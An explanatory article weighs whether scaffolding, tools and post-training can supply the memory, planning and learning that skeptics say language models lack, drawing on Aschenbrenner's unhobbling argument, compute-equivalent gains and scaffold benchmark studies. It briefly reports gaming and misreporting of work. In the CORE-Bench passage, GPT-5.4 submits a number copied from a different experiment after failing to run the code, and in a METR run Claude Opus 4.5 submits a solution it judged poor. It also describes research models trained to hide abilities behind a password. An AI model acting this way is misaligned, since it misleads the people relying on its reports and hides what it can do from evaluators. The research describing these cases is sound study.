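# Can scaffolding, tools and post-training supply what skeptics say language models lack?

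## What do skeptics say language models lack, and where could it be added?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also take in images, write software and operate other programs. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from making these models bigger, training them on more data, and then training them further for particular uses. Several prominent researchers doubt that this approach leads to general intelligence. They think language models lack something that people and animals have, such as lasting memory, the ability to plan, or the ability to learn from experience.

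A common reply to skeptics is that engineers can add what language models lack by writing software around them, giving them tools or training them more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this "unhobbling" because he thinks models already have capabilities they cannot yet use. Skeptics answer that an addition can hide a deficit without removing it. Most of their complaints are based on how a model works without these additions.

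### From text to the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce one token, the program represents each token of the text so far as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses the network's weights, which are numbers stored inside it. A large model has billions of them. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A token with score z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, describes the same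 loop in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

A language model can draw on its weights and its context window. The weights store the results of training and are the same for every user. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time: instructions, the conversation, any documents and the model's own output so far.

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. LeCun put the usual amount of text at around 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions.

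Post-training changes the same weights again. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training raises the probability of the successful ones. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier to judge success, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, software tests, proof checkers and other models trained to grade among the options. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder points out that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the grade comes only at the end and applies to every step, so the model learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a solution.

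Language models forget what happened in earlier sessions because their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use. A correction typed into a conversation enters the context window and affects every later token of that session, but the next session starts from the same weights without that text. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes writing an essay with a model. He found its first few paragraphs bad, rewrote one and told the model so, and its suggestions improved. When the session closed, the model lost what it had picked up about his taste. Products that seem to remember a user usually save some text and put it back into the context window.

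### The claimed gaps

LeCun's list is the best known. He told Fridman that intelligent behavior requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models have these only in a very primitive form or not at all. He argued that people decide what they mean before they find the words, whereas a model produces one word after another, much as a distracted person answers an easy question. To support his point about the physical world, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around fifty times what a model gets from its training text. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the world and that text can't convey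 enough of it.

He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considers language models a dead end. His emphasis has moved, though. According to a Chinese report of a talk he gave in Seoul in October, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that the models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said they fall short in the physical world, which is much less predictable.

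Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, makes a more testable claim. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that a language model cannot by itself produce reliable plans or check them. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. They also used block-stacking problems and disguised versions that renamed the actions and objects but kept the same underlying structure. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems and none of the 600 disguised ones. Renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, so they concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans that resembled the problem.

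These scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, with no planning aids, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from the same benchmark family, including disguised ones. That result does not meet Kambhampati's demand for a guarantee, because a high average does not guarantee that any single plan is correct.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, objects to how the field measures ability. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By that standard, a high score after enormous practice is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet has accused OpenAI of having "set back progress to AGI [artificial general intelligence] by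 five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Joscha Bach, another researcher, made a similar complaint to Musser (September 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*), saying that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn better.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to what language models learn from. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he says that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what follows and adjusts. He argues that a language model has no goal in the outside world and so cannot tell a right action from a wrong one. Patel points to models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning and so seemed to have the goal of solving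 problems. Sutton accepts that they had a goal in that case, but holds that mathematics is mainly computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned by acting in it. He puts his objection more briefly in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says of the models that "their weights never change."

Patel raised a related worry, based on his own use of models, in a June 2025 essay. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, and that models have no comparable way to improve. He compares the current way of teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He thinks people learn at work largely by noticing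 that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He says models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but that both are differences of degree.

Sutskever's complaint falls under several of these. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they need far more data and carry less of what they learn over to new situations. He compares a model to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to a student who did well after 100 and will probably have the better career. He suspects that people have a better way of learning, because evolution might explain why they see and walk so well but can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or code. He thinks machines can have it too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants explicit symbols that a program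 manipulates by rule. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites models that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but failed with many.

### Three places to add a component

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to keep the accounts for a month, entering new invoices in a new session each day. On the third day, the shopkeeper explains that a drinks supplier charges a returnable deposit on its crates, which should be recorded separately from the cost of the drinks. The model records the deposits correctly for the rest of that session, but on the fourth day it again counts them as part of the cost of the drinks.

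One remedy is to add something around the model at run time and leave its weights unchanged. A scaffold, meaning software that calls the model repeatedly and keeps information between calls, can store the ledger and the owner's remark in files and load them each morning. It can also run a small program that rejects any entry whose debits and credits differ. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests this sort of addition by comparing models that answer directly, models that first write out their reasoning, and models inside an agent program that can read and write files and has instructions to record each state of the problem in them. Kambhampati's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, is another remedy of this kind. The model suggests plans, external critics test them, and their objections go back to the model for another try.

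Post-training makes the addition by changing the model's weights. A developer could have the model practice on thousands of simulated months of accounts, with a checker supplying the reward. The weights would then encode how deposits usually work, though not what this particular owner wants. The same checker can also be used at run time, but its help then ends when someone switches it off, whereas the effect of training persists.

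The third possibility is to change the architecture, meaning how the network is designed and how it learns. The model might change its own weights when the owner corrects it, which is close to what Sutton wants. LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of things, so that a system can compare actions before choosing one. AMI Labs is developing world models that make these predictions in an abstract form and leave out details nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet in the next frame of a video.

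The boundary between an extended language model and a new kind of system is not sharp. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that he does not object to pretraining or post-training as long as learning continues afterwards. Sutton thinks a language model is the wrong place to start.

### Three meanings of "supply"

Whether any of these remedies supplies what is missing depends on how strictly we define "supply". In the test sense, a component has been supplied when the whole system passes the tests that people wanted the component for. For example, a system that keeps a shop's accounts passes if they balance at the end of the month and agree with those of a competent bookkeeper. Most benchmark results are evidence of this kind, and for many buyers it would be enough.

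In the general sense, a system must succeed equally well across domains without being designed for each task. If an engineer has to write new checks and instructions before the shop's system can work at a dental practice that bills insurers, some of the competence was the engineer's. Post-training raises the same question. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that the laboratories were trying to train a range of skills into models, and thought this made little sense if a human-like learner was close. Javed asks who would make the training data if all the engineers went on vacation.

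In the process sense, the system must also succeed by the same kind of process as the ability the skeptic says it lacks. Kambhampati objects to fine-tuning on these grounds in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He holds that it turns a planning task into approximate recall from memory, however good the score. The abstract of a later talk, Harvey Mudd College's *CS Colloquium*, extends the doubt to models trained to reason, and raises the question of whether their training merely builds the verifier's signal into the model bit by bit.

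In the shop, a model that looks up "crates: deposit account" in its notes and a model that has learned how this owner thinks may produce identical ledgers. Telling them apart would require changing the situation, for instance by deleting the note, or by having another supplier charge a deposit on gas cylinders without mentioning it to the model. Even then, people would disagree about what the result showed, because nobody has settled how alike two processes must be to count as the same kind.

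Patel distinguished between these senses in his bets of June 2025. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work.

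## What is the unhobbling argument?

*Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, makes the best-known case for expecting scaffolding, tools and post-training to work. In it, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, explains unhobbling with a comparison. Someone who had to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, but might solve it with scratch paper. Aschenbrenner says that until recently, people had been making language models answer in the first way.

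The argument has four steps. First, a model has to build up a great deal of knowledge to predict text well, but initially it uses that knowledge only to predict text. Second, inexpensive changes let it use more of that knowledge. Third, engineers will keep finding such changes, because the models of 2024 still lacked obvious things, such as long-term memory. Fourth, the models themselves will keep getting bigger and better, and by 2027 the two trends together will have turned a chatbot into something like a remote coworker.

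Aschenbrenner cites GPT-4 as evidence that cheap changes can improve a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested it on tasks that required acting over several steps. The base model completed 5% of them, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released completed 20%. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised the share to nearly 40%. All three versions came from the same pretraining run. Aschenbrenner concluded that in GPT-4 "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there" and that most of its limitations came from how people had constrained it.

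### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner thought three further changes would matter most. The first was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or messages. A long enough context window could hold all of that. He had some evidence that models could learn this way. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same materials.

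The second change was more computation at answer time. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. By that measure, GPT-4 could think for a few minutes, or some hundreds of tokens, before it went off track. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. To guess how much the extra tokens might help, he used a 2021 result on the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less in training. If language models behaved similarly, using 10,000 times more tokens would help about as much as 1,000 times more pretraining.

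The third was ordinary computer use, so that a model could join calls, send email and run the same programs as its colleagues.

To forecast how much the underlying models would improve, he added up orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. Training computation and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times, so four years of both trends would give four orders of magnitude. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 assumed somewhat faster growth, for a total of about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six.

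This sum leaves out unhobbling, the most distinctive part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He called it the hardest to quantify and left it off his graph, though he thought its contribution was at least roughly similar in size.

### Measuring an improvement in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

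For example, suppose a test score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new way of prompting adds 7 points. A model without the new prompting would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much compute to match it. If the prompting added 14 points, the multiplier would be about 25. Doubling the points squares the multiplier, so small errors in the scores can change the compute estimate a lot.

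Davidson and colleagues made this calculation for a verifier trained to check every step of a math solution instead of only the final answer. The verifier raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Using 200 times more training compute had raised accuracy by 20 points, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to using about 8 times more training compute (200^(8/20)).

They sorted techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each, with their estimates.

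| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to call a calculator, search engine and other programs | None to over 20, depending on the task | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
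| Choosing among answers | A verifier that rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in math | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They estimated the gains entirely from other people's published results, which often gave only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Later accounts simplified these findings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the typical gain at approximately 5, and Aschenbrenner gave a range of 5 to 30.

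They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful as one trained with five times the compute. More training tends to improve nearly all of a model's abilities, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The model that learned to call tools did no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

The measure can't be calculated when no amount of training would give the same result, because C′ then does not exist. A bare model can't browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, for example, however long its developers train it. The measure is also misleading when more training barely helps on a benchmark, because almost any technique's effect then looks enormous. One of their estimates, for fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, was 1.2 million, and they said that some of these figures were implausibly high.

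Gains may not multiply when techniques are combined, either. Five techniques that each gave a fivefold gain would together give a 3,125-fold gain if they multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true figure would be much lower, but few studies had reported results for techniques both separately and together. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because he adds orders of magnitude, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) points out that this amounts to multiplying the gains. If two techniques correct the same mistakes, counting both gains in full overstates the total.

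### Is the capability there beforehand?

A latent capability is something a model could do but does not do when simply asked. This label is easy to apply after the fact, because people can say the ability was latent if a new technique raises the score, and that the model is still hobbled if the technique fails. Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-school student is open to this complaint. He blames hobbling for most of GPT-4's failures to behave like one, so the comparison describes a hypothetical model that nobody had tested.

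Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score before any training. They propose measuring how much information training has to add before the ability appears.

Before each training example, they record the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and convert it to bits. Probability p converts to −log₂ p bits, so a certain answer counts as 0 bits and a one-in-four guess as 2. They add up the bits over n examples as the model learns, then subtract n times the finished model's average number of bits per new example. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the information that the model absorbed and can use again.

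Suppose two models start out guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach 0.2 bits after training on 1,000 examples. The first model's loss falls to 0.2 bits right after the first example, so it has absorbed 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits per example, 0.9 above its final loss, so it has absorbed about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first evidently needed very little information to improve.

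Real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many of a model's weights training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Changes to so few weights can't hold much knowledge of a subject, so most of what the models needed must have been there already.

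Another approach is to hide an ability on purpose, so the researchers know beforehand that it is present. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to bring them out by other means.

The word "latent" can therefore describe something real, but this has to be shown for each ability. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a better attempt might succeed. These tests also concern training, whereas a scaffold can contribute competence of its own. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that scaffolds built by stronger models helped much more than those a model built for itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reported that models trained to reproduce the work of a scaffolded model of the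 same size still fell short of it. Some of what a scaffold adds is therefore hard to describe as the model's own unused ability.

### Why prompts brought out reasoning but not agency

Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest example of drawing out an ability that a model already has. When people showed large models a few worked solutions, or just told them to think step by step, scores rose without further training. Nobody found a similar prompt that turned a model into a competent agent, one that pursues a goal through many actions and recovers from its mistakes. Some skeptics concluded that the models had a latent ability to reason but not to act as agents.

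Aschenbrenner gives a plausible explanation in a footnote. The internet contains very few records of a person's complete train of thought over a month of work on a project, so training on internet text didn't push models to learn this kind of thinking. Worked solutions to math problems, by contrast, fill textbooks and forums. However, he also says that unlocking longer work "will require a new kind of training" to teach the model extra skills, which weakens his claim that the ability was already there. He seems to think that most of the component skills were present and that training had to teach the model to combine them.

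Early agents fit that description, showing weak signs of agency. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which agents could search a computer's files for a password, but none managed harder tasks such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

The proposal to let models think for longer was the least developed part of Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay. It required a model to stay on track over millions of tokens, and he could only suggest that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it to correct errors and make plans. Critics could fairly say that this restated the problem. A few months later OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. Simple prompting had never produced reasoning of that length and quality, so prompting's failure to produce agency did not show that training would fail too. Whether training created this ability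 or brought out one the model already had is a separate question, which researchers study by comparing large numbers of answers from before and after training.

### Do the gains run out?

Davidson and colleagues thought majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer, might be a one-time gain because a much better way of voting is hard to imagine. They expected more from new tools, better training data and better scaffolds. The verifier that checks each step had already improved on an earlier one that judged only final answers. They also found that larger models often benefit more from these improvements. Small models, for instance, struggled to learn to use tools at all. If that pattern holds, engineers can bring out new abilities in each larger generation of models, even after they have run out of ways to improve the previous one.

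Reasoning models are the best evidence that these gains can continue, because they arrived after the 2023 review and had about as large an effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on difficult science questions and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 9. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10, and training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. These figures are uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from.

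The improvement was also fairly broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially none. But it was much larger in mathematics and programming than in writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also noted that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which suits these models.

The gains now take more compute. In Epoch AI's comparison, extended thinking made a Claude model write 10 to 20 times more tokens. Epoch AI put the extra training compute for reasoning models at probably under 20%, a much higher limit than the 1% typical of the techniques in the 2023 review. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's use of less training compute than GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Post-training was no longer a small addition to pretraining, and some of the continued progress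 came from using more compute for it.

Nobody knows how many improvements remain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every leading company regularly finds improvements equivalent to 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10. If these gains multiply, about thirteen of the smallest would equal one of the largest. Such multipliers can depend on scale, however. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes experiments on pretraining methods in which two innovations accounted for 91% of the estimated efficiency gains at the scale of 2025, and both were worth far less in small models. If unhobbling techniques also depend on scale, a gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on the next.

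Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobblings "are likely finite" and expected progress to slow after this decade. His forecast only requires them to last until a model can do a remote worker's job. *A Bear Case*, a pessimistic forecast written after the release of GPT-4.5, disputes that they will last that long. It predicts that progress will continue, but that no currently known way of improving models will be enough for artificial general intelligence. The two forecasts could agree on what every technique so far has achieved and still differ on whether the remaining ones will lead to an AI worker that can learn a new job.

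### The forecasts so far

The assumption about algorithms has held up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. They put the decline at a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate, a factor of 60 a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score on an index of capabilities. Because the scores are for finished models, this estimate probably includes some of the post-training gains that Aschenbrenner counted separately.

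Of his three changes, longer thinking arrived first and most clearly had the effect he predicted. He also expected AI to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. It has done so on examinations, as the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggest. Developers have also released models that operate a browser or a desktop.

Onboarding is the most doubtful of the three. Context windows grew, but a year after the essay Patel complained that a model forgets what it has learned about him when a session ends. Aschenbrenner had noted part of this problem in another footnote, where he observes that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to move what they learn in context into their weights.

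Several people have graded the essay as a whole. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) checked its main claims in March 2026, using Claude for the substantive analysis. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with unhobbling. According to the scorecard's own disclosure, an AI probably wrote more than 30% of it. Both assessments are informal, and a different choice of predictions would give a different tally.

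The main forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it has a year left. High scores on separate tasks are only indirect evidence for it, because a remote worker also has to find out what needs doing and learn how a particular company works. Aschenbrenner allowed that unhobbling might stop short of this and leave people with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

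## How much does a scaffold add to a fixed model?

Davidson and colleagues had to rely on other people's published results to estimate how much scaffolds add. A more direct test is to keep the model the same, change the software around it and compare the scores. Researchers have since run many such tests, most of them in 2026, and the results range from no measurable difference to more than 50 points out of 100.

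### One run of an agent

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T. C takes the current state s, which consists of the history, the files and the remaining budget, and builds the text C(s) that the model sees. The model replies with an action a, and U carries it out and updates the state. The cycle repeats until T, which checks whether to stop, ends the run.

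*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In one task, the agent had to find the accuracy of a paper's classifier.

The figure was an AUC, which measures how well a program ranks positive cases above negative ones.

The scaffold first sent GPT-5.4 its instructions, a description of the available tools and the task. The model proposed running the paper's demonstration script. This proposal was only text, so the scaffold ran the command. The script crashed because the folder's path was too long for a type of connection used by the script's parallel data-loading processes. The scaffold added the error message to the history and called the model again. The model worked out the cause and proposed turning off the parallel processes, and the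 script then finished. The run took 69 messages in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and 47 in OpenCode, an open-source one.

A run can also end because it reaches a limit on time, tokens or steps. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 computed the right figure inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, but the run counted as a failure because the 45-minute limit expired before the scaffold collected the answer.

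### Changing the loop

In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model just acts, reads the result and acts again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. Most of the more elaborate designs change one or two of these.

In a planner-executor design, the model first writes a plan without access to tools, and then a fresh prompt gives it the plan and the tools. This can keep a long run on course, but it can also keep the model following a bad plan. In February 2026, METR described a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

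Other scaffolds use extra model calls to choose each action. In Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, one call suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions in parallel, and further calls rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, so the extra calls help only if the model can tell a good action from a bad one.

An agent can also hand part of its job to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own context. Claude Code uses them to search code or plan next steps. Delegating does not guarantee a better score. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared two scaffolds on accounting work, and the models that delegated most were not the ones that gained most from switching scaffolds.

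Context compaction lets a run continue when its history outgrows the context window. The scaffold has a model summarize the older history and continues from the summary, which may omit a detail that matters later. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, has no compaction. In one test with a mid-sized model, 11 of its 45 runs overflowed the window and stopped, but most of those were on tasks the model also failed in scaffolds with compaction.

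### Where the scaffold made a large difference

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds (ReAct, a planner-executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater). Starace wrote down his predictions before collecting data. He ran the models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that calls for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the team scaffold.

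Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Claude models mostly fit that pattern on the easier questions, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest. The team design clearly helped the Claude models on the harder questions, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. He had also expected planning ahead to help with questions about attached files, but it didn't.

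The 28-point gap excludes many runs in the two elaborate scaffolds that broke because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may partly explain its lower score. The two elaborate scaffolds shared their tools and had nearly equal estimated effects for Opus. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have left more for an outside planner to do.

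Even larger gaps appear in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), which reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks under common conditions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) highlights the leaderboard's results on a small set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of them with a scaffold made for software repair and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points.

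Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the same leaderboard and found cases where one scaffold matched another's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They caution that nearly all their comparisons were against one general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action. If that scaffold is poor, the others look better than they are.

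The best-known jump from changing the scaffold came on CORE-Bench. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark developers' own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The developers then checked the failures by hand. They accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and dropped one task that nobody could reproduce any more, which raised the score to 95%. So the new scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points and better grading for the other 17. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

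Nadgir and colleagues later repaired the benchmark and added new tasks. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The smaller gap suggests that faulty tasks had exaggerated the first one, though the two versions don't contain the same tasks. GPT-5.4 still showed a large gap, scoring 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI. In CORE-Agent, it read its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. When it did this because it had given up on the code, it was right only about half the time. On the AUC task, it found that the links to the data were broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

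### Where it made almost none

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that models would have longer horizons in Claude Code and Codex than in METR's simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. A METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found no clear advantage over earlier runs in METR's scaffolds. In repeated resampling of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time. Codex beat Triframe only 14.5% of the time, which is too weak to establish that Codex is worse. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

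The commercial scaffolds may have been at some disadvantage because their makers built them mainly for use with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and that of Inkling, the weakest model, by 7.5. The paper also measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in whether a run solved its task. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation, differences between models for 2.7%, differences between scaffolds for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

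### What a share of variance means

The scaffold accounts for 0.3% of the variation in single pass-or-fail outcomes, and the model for 2.7%. These shares are small because most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the tasks and from luck. The nine combinations of model and scaffold solved 93.9% of the tasks on average, and an outcome with that average has a variance of 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. The models averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%. The variance of these averages is about 0.0015, which is 2.6% of 0.057 and close to the published share. A gap of more than 8 points between the best and the worst model therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The scaffolds' averages ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, and this 3-point spread accounts for the 0.3%.

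The split between model and scaffold also depends on which models are tested. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have nearly equal scores, both close to the maximum, so without Inkling the model's share and the scaffold's would both be close to zero. Adding a much weaker fourth model would increase the model's share, even if every scaffold worked as before.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ordering, with scaffolds causing 7.8 times as much variance as models. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But they had chosen their three models because a leaderboard ranked them close together, and one of their three scaffolds had no compaction, no retries after a failed tool call and no checks on the output. The result is useful to someone choosing among similar models, but it can't show that models matter less in general. Zhang and colleagues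 limit their claim to models of comparable ability on long tasks.

The scaffold accounts for a larger share of the variance when scores are averaged over tasks, because averaging removes the differences between tasks and much of the luck. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. Using average scores, they attributed about a quarter of the variance to the scaffold and its pairing with the model. If we count only the model, the scaffold and their pairing in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 shares, the last two make up about a fifth, so the two studies roughly agree.

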